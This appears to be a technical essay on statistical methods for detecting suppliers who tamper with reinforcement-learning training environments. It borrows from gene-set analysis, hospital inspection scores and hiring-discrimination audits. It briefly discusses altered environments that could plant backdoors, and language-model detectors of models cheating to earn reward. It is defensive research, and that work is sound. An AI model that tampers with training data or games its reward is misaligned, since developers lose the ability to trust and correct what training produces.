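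A correlation of 0.02 is too small to notice by comparing two environments. It arises if each supplier has its own offset, shared by all its environments, with a standard deviation of 0.14 (the square root of 0.02) in standardized units. For environments with 64 rollouts and a predicted pass rate of 25%, an offset of that size shifts the pass rate by less than one percentage point. More rollouts raise the correlation, because they reduce the independent noise but not the offset. With 1,024 rollouts, the same offset produces a correlation of about 0.25, if the only other source of variation is chance in the rollouts.

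The table shows how often a test with a nominal rate of 0.1% flags a clean supplier.

| Environments from the supplier | ρ = 0.005 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.14% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 38% |

Large suppliers are therefore far more likely to be falsely flagged than small ones with the same habits. Their extra environments also add less evidence than they seem to. At ρ = 0.02, 100 environments provide as much information as 34 independent ones, and adding more environments can never provide more information than 50 independent ones would.

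No estimate of this correlation for training environments appears to be public. Geneticists test genes with a common function as groups, and they have measured the equivalent correlation within such groups. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* reports an average correlation of 0.020 in a set of 611 transcripts. The variance factor was 13.4, so the set carried about as much information as 46 independent transcripts.

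Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, measured what happens when analysts ignore such correlations. In each of 202 gene expression datasets, they randomly reassigned the samples to treatment groups 10,000 times, so that any significant gene set had to be a false positive. A common test that assumes independence, with a Bonferroni correction at 5%, should have found a significant set in at most 5% of these reshuffled datasets. It often found one in more than 50%, and sometimes in more than 80%. The same gene sets also tended to come up in the real data, where a researcher could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. A clean supplier with a stable quirk would likewise be flagged repeatedly.

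### Shared code and careless quality control

Barber and Denain report that a single simulated application, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, might support hundreds of tasks. A fault in the application affects all of them. Suppliers have a strong reason to reuse what they have built, because simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee put good copies of complex products such as Slack at around $300,000. A researcher at an AI developer also complained that everyone has a language model write a buggy copy of a website, and that this has produced many useless environments.

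Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, describes faults of this kind, drawing on several years of reading training records, including work on Google's Gemini models. In one example, a simulated customer database returns data that are minutes old when under load. The agent acts sensibly on the old data and gets a penalty. This fault would lower the pass rate of every task that uses the database, but only on busy days. In another example, a simulated help desk rewards the agent for marking a ticket as resolved, even if the customer still has the problem. That would raise pass rates across all of a supplier's help-desk tasks, much as deliberate tampering might.

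Some simulated services return a default value when a request takes too long, so certain actions seem to succeed every time. Others don't reset completely, so data left over from one attempt affect the next, and the rollouts within an environment depend on each other. If 64 rollouts have an average correlation of 0.02, the variance of the pass count is 1 + 63 × 0.02 = 2.26 times its binomial value, and the environment's z-score has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.

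These are one practitioner's observations, without counts, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that a failure rate above 5% suggests a problem in the environment's software rather than in the model.

Staff can also cause scores to be correlated. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was hard to make sure that contractors don't just use language models to write the tasks. If contractors at several suppliers use the same model, patterns in its output could make even different suppliers' scores correlated.

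### Domain, difficulty and date of delivery

Suppliers also specialise, so a small error in the difficulty model for one type of task can add up across a supplier's environments. Suppose the model predicts a pass rate of 25% for spreadsheet tasks, but the true rate is 27%. With 64 rollouts, each spreadsheet environment's expected z-score is 0.37. A clean supplier with 100 of these environments has an expected S of 3.7 and a 73% chance of being flagged, almost as high as the tampering supplier's 82%.

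Comparing each environment with the average for its domain removes this error, but it also removes part of the effect of any tampering. If a supplier provides a share s of a domain and the other suppliers there are clean, the expected value of its standardised score is multiplied by √(1 − s). If the tampering supplier in the running example provides half of its domain, its expected score falls from 4 to 2.8 and its chance of being flagged falls from 82% to about 40%. If it provides nine tenths, the chance is about 3%. A supplier with a domain to itself can't be tested this way.

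The way a supplier selects tasks can make them seem to get harder when they haven't. Some buyers require at least one success in 64 rollouts. A task with a true pass rate of 1% meets that requirement 47% of the time, and the tasks that do have an average observed pass rate of 2.1%. If the developer uses those same rollouts as the baseline, these tasks will later seem, on average, to have become about twice as hard. The developer can avoid this error by measuring the baseline with a fresh set of rollouts after selection.

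A model often improves fastest in environments it has only recently encountered, so a supplier with a new delivery may show rising pass rates in all its environments. Older deliveries can look unusually hard because the tasks the model has learned have been removed. Barber and Denain report that a developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. An early supplier's remaining tasks are then mostly ones the model has failed to learn, while a new supplier still has its full set.

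Spiegelhalter and colleagues list similar reasons a hospital can look suspicious. Indicators based on many cases can show differences that are statistically clear but too small to matter. Other indicators mainly reflect policy choices or poor adjustment for the kinds of patients a hospital treats. The last reason is a real difference in quality, which is what the regulator wants to find.

### A random effect for suppliers

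One correction applies the additive adjustment for single environments to suppliers' averages. With ω again as the standard deviation of the supplier effect, it takes three steps:

1. Adjust the z-scores for domain, difficulty and date, then average them for each supplier.
2. Calculate the variance of these averages across suppliers and subtract 1/n, the part that independent noise would produce. The remainder estimates ω².
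3. Divide each supplier's average by √(ω² + 1/n).

If the averages have a variance of 0.03 and each supplier has 100 environments, ω² is 0.02. The tampering supplier's average of 0.4 then gives a score of 2.3 instead of 4. The method assumes that most suppliers are clean, that their harmless offsets follow a normal distribution, and that large and small suppliers vary by the same amount.

The correction's weak point is the estimate of ω². With 50 clean suppliers and a true variance factor of 2.98, the estimated factor will usually fall between 1.9 and 4.3. An estimate of 1.9 raises the false flag rate from 0.1% to 0.7%, while an estimate of 4.3 lowers it to about 0.01% and makes the test miss more tampering. With only 8 suppliers in a domain, the estimated factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1, which means no correction, to nearly 7.

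A developer can allow for this uncertainty by estimating the variance from the other suppliers and taking the cut-off from a t-distribution. That raises the cut-off from 3.09 to about 3.3 with 50 suppliers, and to about 4.8 with 8. Since nobody has measured the correlation, another option is to repeat the test under several assumed values, as *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* does for gene sets with 0.01 and 0.05. A supplier with 100 environments and S = 5 has a p-value of 0.0002 under the lower value and 0.02 under the higher one, so it would be flagged at 0.001 only under the lower value.

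Correlation can also vary within a supplier, for example if 80 of its environments come from one template and 20 are unrelated. Spiegelhalter and colleagues weight each score by 1 divided by the sum of its correlations with all the scores, including itself. If the 80 have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, each gets about a ninth of the weight of an unrelated environment. If every environment has the same shift, the weighted sum is as informative as 29 independent environments, while a plain sum is only as informative as 14. But if someone has tampered only with the template, the weights make the tampering harder to detect.

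### Brown's method for Fisher's statistic

Fisher's statistic needs a different correction because it adds logarithms of p-values. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out Brown's method, which matches the statistic F to a rescaled chi-squared distribution:

1. The mean of F is 2n, with or without correlation.
2. Its variance is 4n plus twice the sum of the covariances between −2 ln pᵢ and −2 ln pⱼ, over all pairs of environments.
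3. Set c = variance / (2 × mean) and f = 2 × mean² / variance, and compare F/c with a chi-squared distribution with f degrees of freedom.

If two normal z-scores have a correlation of 0.02, numerical integration gives a covariance of about 0.065 between their terms in F. A supplier with 100 environments has 4,950 pairs, so the variance of F rises from 400 to about 1,050. The scale factor c is then 2.6, the degrees of freedom f are 76, and the cut-off for a p-value of 0.001 rises from 267.5 to about 315. Without this correction, Fisher's method would flag a clean supplier about 2.6% of the time instead of 0.1%.

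With the correction, Fisher's method still detects the tampering supplier about 60% of the time, while the corrected Stouffer test detects it only 22% of the time. Fisher's method does better because it gives more weight to high scores. The 20 tampered environments produce several of these, while a small shared offset moves many scores slightly.

Brown's method assumes that each pair of z-scores is jointly normal, and *Meta-Analysis of Pathway Enrichment* notes that the method uses a known covariance matrix. A developer can't estimate 4,950 correlations from one round of scores, so it has to simplify, for example by assuming one correlation within each template and another between templates. Each p-value must also be correct on its own, a condition that *Directional integration and pathway enrichment analysis for multi-omics data* states for all the combination methods it uses. Fisher's method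 was very sensitive to scores with too wide a spread, and Brown's correction doesn't fix that.

### Shuffling supplier labels

Shuffling scores among suppliers, the permutation test already suggested for calibrating the combined scores, can also adjust for domain if the developer shuffles only within each domain. A supplier that sells only spreadsheet tasks is then compared with random selections of spreadsheet tasks, so an error in the predicted difficulty of spreadsheets no longer counts against it. The developer can also shuffle within bands of difficulty and delivery date, as long as each group contains several suppliers. A supplier's p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, in which its score is at least as high as its real score.

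The test assumes that clean environments in the same group are interchangeable, and shared code violates this assumption. If shuffling can assign a supplier's label to any of the 5,000 environments, the 100 that receive it include about two from each supplier. The suppliers' offsets mostly cancel, so the shuffled scores have a variance of about 1. Each real score contains 100 copies of the same offset, so the real scores have a variance of 2.98. The test therefore flags clean suppliers about 3.7% of the time, the same rate as without shuffling.

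Geneticists call this the choice of sampling unit. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* explains that shuffling genes assumes they are independent, whereas shuffling whole subjects' labels does not. When Gatti and colleagues shuffled whole samples, keeping the genes measured in each sample together, the false positive rate returned to its intended level.

For environments, the developer could shuffle whole templates, keeping all the environments built from one template together. This preserves correlation within templates but breaks up correlation from shared staff. Moving each supplier's environments as a single block would preserve all the correlation, but it only swaps the suppliers' names, so the test gives a supplier's rank among 50 and the smallest possible p-value is 0.02.

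When a supplier delivers an update, the developer can use a test closer to Gatti and colleagues' method. The developer runs several rounds of checks before and after the update, then shuffles the "before" and "after" labels of whole rounds. This keeps scores from the same round together, and comparing before with after cancels constant differences between suppliers. Four rounds on each side allow only 70 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.014. Reaching 0.001 takes at least seven rounds on each side, which allow 3,432 arrangements. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* also warns that label shuffling performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group. The rounds must be interchangeable if the update changed nothing, so the developer needs to run them on a frozen copy of the model. The test can't detect tampering that was already present in the first delivery.

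### What adjustment can hide

All these corrections reduce the chance of catching a supplier that has tampered. With the random effect at a correlation of 0.02, the chance of flagging the tampering supplier falls from 82% to 22%. More environments would help only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number, the corrected score would average 0.4/0.14, or 2.8, if one fifth of them were altered, still below the cut-off of 3.09.

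Genetic studies show the same trade-off. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied a method that corrects for correlation to seven datasets in which a simpler test had found both a true and a false gene set. The correction removed the false result in all seven datasets but missed the true one in two.

A stronger correction is to compare each environment only with its own supplier's average, but this completely hides tampering that affects all of a supplier's environments. Tampering with only 20 of them remains partly detectable, because subtracting the supplier's average of 0.4 leaves the altered environments at about 1.6 and the others at −0.4.

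Adjusting for a supplier's own conduct could also hide an attack. If a developer assumes that a supplier with many crashes and grading errors is careless, and raises its expected score, an attacker could disguise an alteration as a bug and the adjustment would excuse it. Adjusting for properties that the developer can check independently, such as the subject of a task, seems safer. It also helps to keep the unadjusted score, because a supplier that stands out only before adjustment probably has a fault worth repairing, even if the evidence doesn't support an accusation.

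### How a hospital regulator's pooled scores performed

Data from England's hospital regulator provide a rare test of pooled suspicion scores against later inspections. The regulator's first system, introduced in 2005–2006, screened hospital trusts' own declarations that they met national standards. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the regulator inspected the 10% of trusts with the most doubtful declarations and a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group, so the screening found problems more often than random selection did.

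Its successor, the Care Quality Commission, introduced a simpler system called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013. The system gave each trust 0, 1 or 2 points on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. A trust's risk score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total, with every indicator weighted equally.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections of 90 trusts between 2013 and 2015. They matched each inspection with the trust's most recent earlier score, which was 77 days old on average. In each inspection, a large expert team had rated the trust as outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate.

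| Risk band | Inspections | Rated "requires improvement" or "inadequate" | Rated "inadequate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 27 | – | 6 (22%) |
| 2–6 | 76 | – | 7 (9%) |
| 1–3 | 50 | 39 (78%) | – |
| 4–6 | 53 | 43 (81%) | – |

Trusts in the three high-risk bands were no more likely to get a poor rating than other trusts. Treating those bands as a prediction of a poor rating was correct in 47.6% of cases, while predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been correct in 80%. The top band had a higher share of inadequate trusts, but it contained only 6 of the 13, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

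Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the regulator can't use the scores to set priorities. That seems right for poor ratings in general but slightly too strong for the worst trusts. The ratio of 22% to 9% is larger than the earlier system achieved, and 13 cases are too few to be conclusive. The regulator may also have used other information to decide which trusts to inspect early, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

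*Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) examined whether better weights would have helped, using the first inspections of all 156 trusts. Only 57 usable indicators had complete data, and those data covered 120 trusts. A model fitted to the half inspected first reproduced every rating in that half but predicted only 24% of the rest correctly, one percentage point better than chance. The model had almost as many indicators as trusts to fit, so it almost certainly learned noise, and this result alone doesn't show that the indicators were worthless. Machine learning methods didn't produce a useful model either.

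*Detecting Failure*, King's College London's account of the impact of its own research, quotes the regulator's reply, which was given in written evidence to Parliament in 2017. The regulator said it had evaluated the risk score, individual indicators and combinations of them, and had built what it learned into a new system called Insight. Insight would use data on individual locations and services as well as whole trusts. In the quoted passages, the regulator doesn't dispute the findings.

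The hospital results don't show that pooling scores by supplier would fail. The hospital indicators came from administrative data collected for other purposes, whereas a developer's scores come from rollouts in the environments themselves. The inspectors were also judging the broad quality of care, which is a much wider question than whether someone altered an environment. About 80% of inspections led to a poor rating, so deciding where to inspect first mattered less than it would for a developer looking for one bad supplier in 50.

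Some of the possible explanations for the failure do apply to suppliers. One is that averages for a whole trust hid poor care in particular departments, just as 80 clean environments can dilute the evidence from 20 altered ones. Allen and colleagues also criticise the division of indicators into three bands, but the effect of banding on supplier monitoring would depend on the pattern of tampering. Suppose a developer gave an environment 1 point for a z-score above 2 and 2 points for one above 3, and flagged suppliers with at least 10 points. If scores were independent, this rule would flag a supplier with 20 environments shifted by 2 about 94% of the time, more often than Stouffer's sum would, but a supplier with all 100 environments shifted by 0.4 only about 9% of the time.

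Another possible explanation is that the scores and the inspectors measured different things. A supplier score built on pass rates could have the same problem, and the developer would discover it only by comparing scores with inspection results. King's College London says the regulator didn't know that its scores failed to predict ratings until the researchers told it in June 2015, about two years after the system began. A developer could make the comparison sooner for accidental defects, which are common, but may never have enough confirmed cases of tampering to do the same.

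## Deciding which suppliers and which environments to act on

A suspicious supplier may have delivered 100 environments, most of them clean. To find the altered ones, a developer can first select suppliers by their combined scores, then test each environment from those suppliers. Altered environments are much more common among these than in the whole collection, so the same score is much stronger evidence that an environment was altered.

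In the running example, a z-score of 3 multiplies the odds of tampering by exp(2 × 3 − 2), or about 55. The probability that the environment was tampered with is then 18% if the developer starts from the overall rate of 0.4%, but 93% if the developer knows that the supplier has tampered with 20% of its environments. Limiting the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to that supplier's 100 environments also helps. At q = 0.10, it finds an average of about 6 of the 20 tampered environments, compared with 0.5 when it covers all 5,000.

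### The penalty for selecting on the same scores

These figures apply when the developer knows in advance which supplier to examine. In practice, the developer picks a supplier because some of its scores are high, then uses the same scores to pick environments. Suppose all 50 suppliers are clean, each supplies 100 environments, and the developer examines the supplier with the smallest single p-value. The smallest of the 5,000 p-values is below 0.001 about 99% of the time. A p-value that low is flagged when the supplier's 100 environments are tested at q = 0.10, so the second stage almost always flags a clean environment.

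Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, give an example with 100 groups of two tests each, all null. A researcher selects the groups with at least one p-value below 0.05, about 10% of them, and applies a Bonferroni correction at 5% within each. On average, 51% of the selected groups then contain a false discovery. With 20 groups of 100 tests, nearly every group is selected, and an average of 4.9% of the selected groups contain a false discovery. The bias therefore grows as the selection gets stricter.

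Their remedy is to test inside each selected group at the level

Rq/m,

where R is the number of selected groups and m is the number of all groups. If the developer selects R suppliers, each has an expected error of at most Rq/m and counts for 1/R of the average, so it contributes at most q/m. Summing over all m suppliers gives at most q. The proof assumes that different suppliers' p-values are independent. For the Benjamini–Hochberg and Bonferroni procedures, a form of positive dependence is enough.

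If the developer selects one supplier in 50, the level falls from 0.10 to 0.002. The i-th smallest of that supplier's 100 p-values must then be at most 0.002i/100, or 0.00002i, which is the same cut-off as for the whole collection. The second stage again finds about 0.5 of the 20 tampered environments, so the gain in detection disappears. The only remaining benefit is that environments from unselected suppliers no longer cause false flags.

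The adjustment is stricter than necessary for some ways of selecting suppliers because it has to cover almost any of them. If all suppliers are clean and the developer picks the one with the highest Stouffer sum, testing inside it at the full level of 0.10 produces a false flag about 20% of the time, not 99%. If the scores are independent and normal, a developer that selected on the sum can avoid the adjustment by testing the differences between the supplier's scores and their average. These differences are independent of the sum, so they can be tested at the full level. Subtracting the average weakens the tampering signal, but the procedure still finds about 2 of the 20.

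Benjamini and Bogomolov's method controls the average share of false discoveries across selected suppliers, which can differ greatly from the share in the combined list. In one of their examples, 36 groups have one correct discovery each, and four groups have ten each, half of them false. The average share of false discoveries per group is 5%, but 26% of all discoveries are false. A team planning its inspections would care more about the combined figure.

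### Testing again with fresh rollouts

The penalty disappears if the selection doesn't depend on the data used in the second stage. A developer can select suppliers with the existing scores, run new rollouts in their environments, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the new scores alone at q = 0.10. Repeating 64 rollouts in each of one supplier's 100 environments takes 6,400 rollouts, 2% of a full round, and restores the 6 detections.

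Since there are so few environments, the developer can also run more rollouts in each. Using 256 rollouts instead of 64 halves the noise, so a shift of 2 standard deviations becomes a shift of 4. The procedure then detects about 19 of the 20 tampered environments, with fewer than two false flags on average.

That calculation assumes that the pass rates of clean environments differ from the predictions only because of chance in the rollouts. If their true pass rates also vary by 4 percentage points around the predictions, and the predicted rate is 25%, quadrupling the rollouts raises the shift only from 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. In that case, the new scores are also not fully independent of the old ones, because an environment that was unusually easy the first time is unusually easy again. The developer should use the same frozen copy of the model in both stages.

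Using half of the existing rollouts for selection and the other half for testing also avoids the penalty, but it weakens both stages. In the running example, splitting cuts the chance that Stouffer's method selects the right supplier from 82% to about 40%.

### How many environments are affected

A supplier-level test can give a positive result because of one very abnormal environment. A partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Ruth Heller proposed in 2008, checks whether at least k of a supplier's n environments are abnormal. The developer discards the k − 1 smallest p-values and combines the remaining n − k + 1, for example with Fisher's method. If only k − 1 environments are abnormal, they can at worst produce the k − 1 smallest p-values, so discarding those removes their influence.

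In the running example, 20 environments are abnormal. Fisher's method with a cut-off of 0.001 has about a 99% chance of detecting that at least one is. A rough calculation gives about a 60% chance of establishing that at least 5 are, and about a 4% chance for at least 10. The developer can test whether at least k environments are abnormal for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first k that the test fails to establish. The last k established is a lower bound on the number of abnormal environments, with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.

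Requiring at least k abnormal environments before acting on a supplier protects suppliers with one or two accidental faults. The rule helps less when such faults are as common as the answer leaks in Zarov and colleagues' collection, because the number of faults from one supplier could then exceed any practical k.

### Limiting errors at both levels

A low false discovery rate for environments doesn't guarantee a low one for suppliers. If nine of ten flagged environments come from a supplier that tampered with them and the tenth comes from a clean supplier, 10% of the flagged environments are false positives, but so are 50% of the suppliers with a flagged environment.

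The p-filter, which Rina Foygel Barber and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2017, controls both rates. It flags an environment only if its own p-value is at most t and its supplier's combined p-value is at most u. For 5,000 environments, 50 suppliers and a limit of 10% at each level, the thresholds must satisfy

5,000t / (number of flagged environments) ≤ 0.10

50u / (number of flagged suppliers) ≤ 0.10.

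A supplier counts as flagged if at least one of its environments is flagged. The p-filter starts with loose thresholds for suppliers and environments and lowers each in turn, no further than necessary, until the conditions for both hold. This protects clean suppliers from being wrongly flagged, but it can never flag more environments than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does, because the condition for environments is already as strict as that procedure.

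Tree-based methods extend the idea to more layers, such as suppliers, templates and environments, and test only what lies below a positive result. One version multiplies the significance level q by the share selected at each step. If q is 0.10 and a developer follows up one of 50 suppliers and then one of that supplier's five templates, the level becomes 0.10 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 0.0004. With 20 environments in the template, a single flagged environment again needs a p-value below 0.00002. An earlier method by Daniel Yekutieli tests every group at the full level q, but its theory assumes that p-values are independent, including those of a group and its members. Fresh rollouts at each layer can come close to meeting that condition.

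### When to test groups separately

Two-stage testing treats suppliers as separate groups. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, considers when groups should be tested separately. He compared brain scans of six dyslexic children and six other children at 15,443 locations. A combined analysis at q = 0.10 flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses flagged 281 in the front half and none in the back. Combining the halves made the test too strict for the front and too lenient for the back.

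Efron relates the two analyses with a simple formula. If fdr(z) is the local false discovery rate in the combined analysis, the rate for group A is

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × π_A0(z) / π_A(z),

where π_A0(z) is group A's share of the null cases with that score and π_A(z) is its share of all cases with that score. In the running example, the tampering supplier provides 1.6% of the clean environments but 19% of all environments with a score of 3. The probability that such an environment is clean therefore falls from 82% to 82% × 1.6/19, or about 7%.

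This formula works for small groups because the developer needs to estimate only the ratio from the group's own data. Efron simulated 5,000 cases, including a group of about 50, half of them non-null with a shift of 2.5. At a score of 2.5, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the group's false discovery rate was 1.6 times that of the combined estimate. Estimating the rate from the group alone would have made the uncertainty about ten times as large.

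Efron also applied the formula to a study of 10,100 genes, in which the combined analysis found just one significant gene. In a set of 40 genes already known to respond to the protein p53, six had less than a 10% chance of being null. Biologists had defined that set before the study, whereas a developer who groups environments after looking at the scores has to adjust the analysis for that choice.

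Separate false discovery analyses usually keep the combined rate near its target, but Efron notes that this can fail when very few flags are expected. If a developer runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately on all 50 suppliers at q = 0.10, it can expect about 6 true flags from the tampering supplier and about 6 false ones from the other 49, so about half the flags are false instead of a tenth. This is still better than the threshold of z > 3, which finds 3 tampered environments and raises 7 false flags.

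The developer must also decide whether to fit a separate null distribution to each group. In Efron's brain-scan data, almost all the scores in one region were high. With a null distribution fitted to that region, none of its 1,956 locations was significant. Efron could not tell whether the scanner was biased there or the children really differed. If a supplier's scores are all slightly high, a separate null distribution could hide a real difference.

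### Audits of large American employers

The closest worked example of pooling many weak signals for each organisation is an experiment on hiring discrimination. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send each job four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The outcome was whether the employer contacted the applicant within 30 days.

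Companies here correspond to suppliers, and jobs to environments. Eight applications provide little information about one job, but a company receives up to 1,000, which is enough to learn a good deal about it. Distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points on average. This gap varied across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after removing sampling error.

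Of the 108 companies, 31 had p-values below 0.05, compared with about five expected if none had discriminated against Black applicants. Kline and colleagues used Storey's method to estimate that at most 39% of the companies had no racial gap. At a false discovery rate of 5%, they flagged 23 companies and expected about one of them to be a mistake. The list shrank only to 20 when they used the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of companies without a gap.

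The results for gender were much weaker. Higher criticism, the test based on the number of small p-values, gave clear evidence that some companies favoured men or women, but the study could flag only one company. The estimated minimum share of companies that discriminate was 17% for gender, compared with 61% for race. Tampering is probably far rarer than either kind of discrimination, so a developer shouldn't expect an audit to produce a long and reliable list of suppliers that tamper.

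The researchers also estimated how widespread discrimination was within a company. If Δ is the average gap across a company's jobs and σ² is the variance of the jobs' true gaps, the share of jobs with a gap is at least

Δ² / (σ² + Δ²).

For the 23 flagged companies, the estimated minimum averaged 20%. The same formula works for suppliers. In the running example, the tampering supplier's average shift is 0.4 and the variance of its true shifts is 0.64, so the minimum is 0.16/0.80, or 20%. This equals the share it altered because all the altered environments have the same shift. With real data, the developer would have to estimate the variance, for instance from the covariance between two rounds of scores, and the resulting minimum would be noisy.

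Because the researchers in this experiment assigned names at random, differences between applicants couldn't systematically explain a gap. A developer comparing suppliers lacks this advantage, because nobody assigns subjects, templates or staff to suppliers at random.

### Why a ranking can mislead

A developer could rank its suppliers by suspicion score and start at the top. In the running example, the tampering supplier has the highest Stouffer sum about 94% of the time. The other 49 are all clean, so their order is due to chance, and a list of the five most suspicious suppliers would include at least four clean ones.

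The economists Jiaying Gu and Roger Koenker criticise what they call the "league table mentality", the habit of reading noisy estimates as a ranking. They propose selecting only the extreme performers, subject to a limit on the false discovery rate. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, extend this approach to several grades. They treat each pair of companies as a bet that pays λ for the correct order, costs 1 for the wrong order and pays nothing for a tie. Betting is worthwhile only if the probability of the chosen order exceeds

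1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.25, the evidence has to favour one order with at least 80% probability.

Bets on separate pairs can contradict each other. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in a draft of the report card, give an example with three companies whose estimated gaps follow normal distributions with means of 2, 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first company is worse than the third with 92% probability, but the probability for each neighbouring pair is only 76%. Judged pair by pair, the first company should tie with the second and the second with the third, but the first should not tie with the third. The procedure therefore chooses all the grades together, minimising the total expected loss while keeping the order consistent.

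The 2024 version sorted 97 companies into three grades, with an expected 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. Only two companies got the worst grade. Adding information about industries produced four grades and put nine companies in the worst one. The 2023 draft had put five there, using the same experiment and the same value of λ. Grades avoid false precision, but a change in the model can still move an organisation from one grade to another.

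### Weighing inspection, lost training and harm

The employer study also models an auditor who decides which companies to investigate, given the cost of an investigation. In one version, the auditor investigates a company if the expected size of its gap exceeds the cost. In the other, the auditor cares only whether the company discriminates at all, and investigates if the probability of that exceeds the cost. The choice between them made little difference. The 23 companies flagged at 5% accounted for about 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and choosing the same number by expected gap would have raised that share by less than a tenth.

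A developer has a third option, which is to remove an environment without inspecting it. Let p be the probability that someone has tampered with it, c the cost of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection recognises tampering, v the training value of a clean environment and H the harm from leaving an altered one in. The expected costs are:

- keep it: pH
- inspect it, and remove it if the inspection finds tampering: c + p(1 − d)H
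- remove it unseen: (1 − p)v.

Inspecting is better than keeping when p exceeds c/(dH). Removing is better than inspecting when p exceeds (v − c)/(v + (1 − d)H). Suppose an inspection costs c = $200 and recognises tampering with probability d = 0.8, a clean environment is worth v = $1,000, and an altered one does H = $10,000 of harm. The two thresholds are then 2.5% and about 27%. The table shows the probability of tampering and the cheapest action for environments from the whole collection and from a supplier known to have altered 20% of its deliveries.

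| z-score | Whole collection | Known tampering supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05%, keep | 3%, inspect |
| 1 | 0.4%, keep | 20%, inspect |
| 2 | 3%, inspect | 65%, remove |
| 3 | 18%, inspect | 93%, remove |
| 4 | 62%, remove | 99%, remove |

The harm is the hardest number to estimate. If it were $100,000 per environment, the thresholds would fall to 0.25% and 3.8%, and removing an environment with a score of 3 would be cheaper than inspecting it. When an environment is cheap and inspections miss one alteration in five, discarding many clean environments can be reasonable. If an environment is expensive or teaches a skill the developer can't get elsewhere, it is worth inspecting rather than removing even when the probability of alteration is much higher.

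Adding up harm one environment at a time is also a simplification. If a backdoor needs many altered examples to work, removing half of them could prevent most of the harm, but if a few are enough, removing half would achieve little. For a supplier with many suspicious environments, it makes more sense to compare the harm from a working backdoor with the cost of inspecting or losing everything the supplier delivered.

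### From fresh rollouts to suspension

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, a developer should begin with steps that take little effort and can be reversed. The first is to run fresh rollouts, which can rule out luck. The Bayesian suspicion scores (B) from independent rounds multiply. Suppose a clean supplier reaches B = 1,000 by chance. Fresh rollouts would typically give it a score of about 0.0002, which brings the product down to 0.2. A tampering supplier would typically get another score in the millions. Fresh rollouts can't rule out a harmless quirk, though, because the quirk would appear in them too.

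While these checks run, the developer can keep the suspicious environments out of training. This causes some delay and perhaps reduces the variety of the training data, but it doesn't require accusing a supplier. If the model has already trained on the environments, the developer also has to test the model or be ready to return to an earlier copy.

The next step is to read the rollouts, and language models can do some of this. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,021 records, some honest and some in which a model had cheated to earn its reward. The best detectors were about 93% accurate and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of the honest records as cheating. For the four strongest models with complete results, accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on the two datasets with long sequences of tool use, which resemble most agent environments. Quan and colleagues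 caution that these datasets also differ from the others in task, length and how their creators checked the labels.

Even at a false alarm rate of 2.2%, the lowest in the study, a language model would wrongly flag about 140 of one supplier's 6,400 rollouts. Its verdicts are therefore more useful for choosing which rollouts a person reads than for judging a supplier. The verdicts concern cheating by the model that produced the rollout, so a person looking for tampering still has to judge whether the rewarded behaviour is desirable.

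Inspecting the code is slower but can explain the score. Engineers can compare each environment with its previous version, examine the grader and the libraries it uses, and run deliberately wrong solutions to see whether they pass. They should start with whatever the suspicious environments share, such as a template. If the cause is an ordinary bug, the supplier can fix it, and the environments can return to training after they are checked again.

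Suspending a supplier is expensive for both sides and hard to undo quietly. A confirmed alteration justifies suspension, and a very high score may justify it when the developer can't inspect the code or the potential harm is extreme. A statistical score alone should not lead to a public accusation. Kline and colleagues named the companies in their experiment but warned readers not to treat the estimates as a legal assessment that any company had broken the law.

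Even a confirmed alteration doesn't show who made it or why. A contractor may have acted alone, or an intruder may have used stolen credentials like those collected by the malicious code in the Mercor breach. The supplier would then also be a victim, and its access records might be the best evidence of what happened. A developer that suspects a compromise therefore has good reason to contact the supplier early. If it suspects the supplier's management, it should save copies of every delivered version before making contact.
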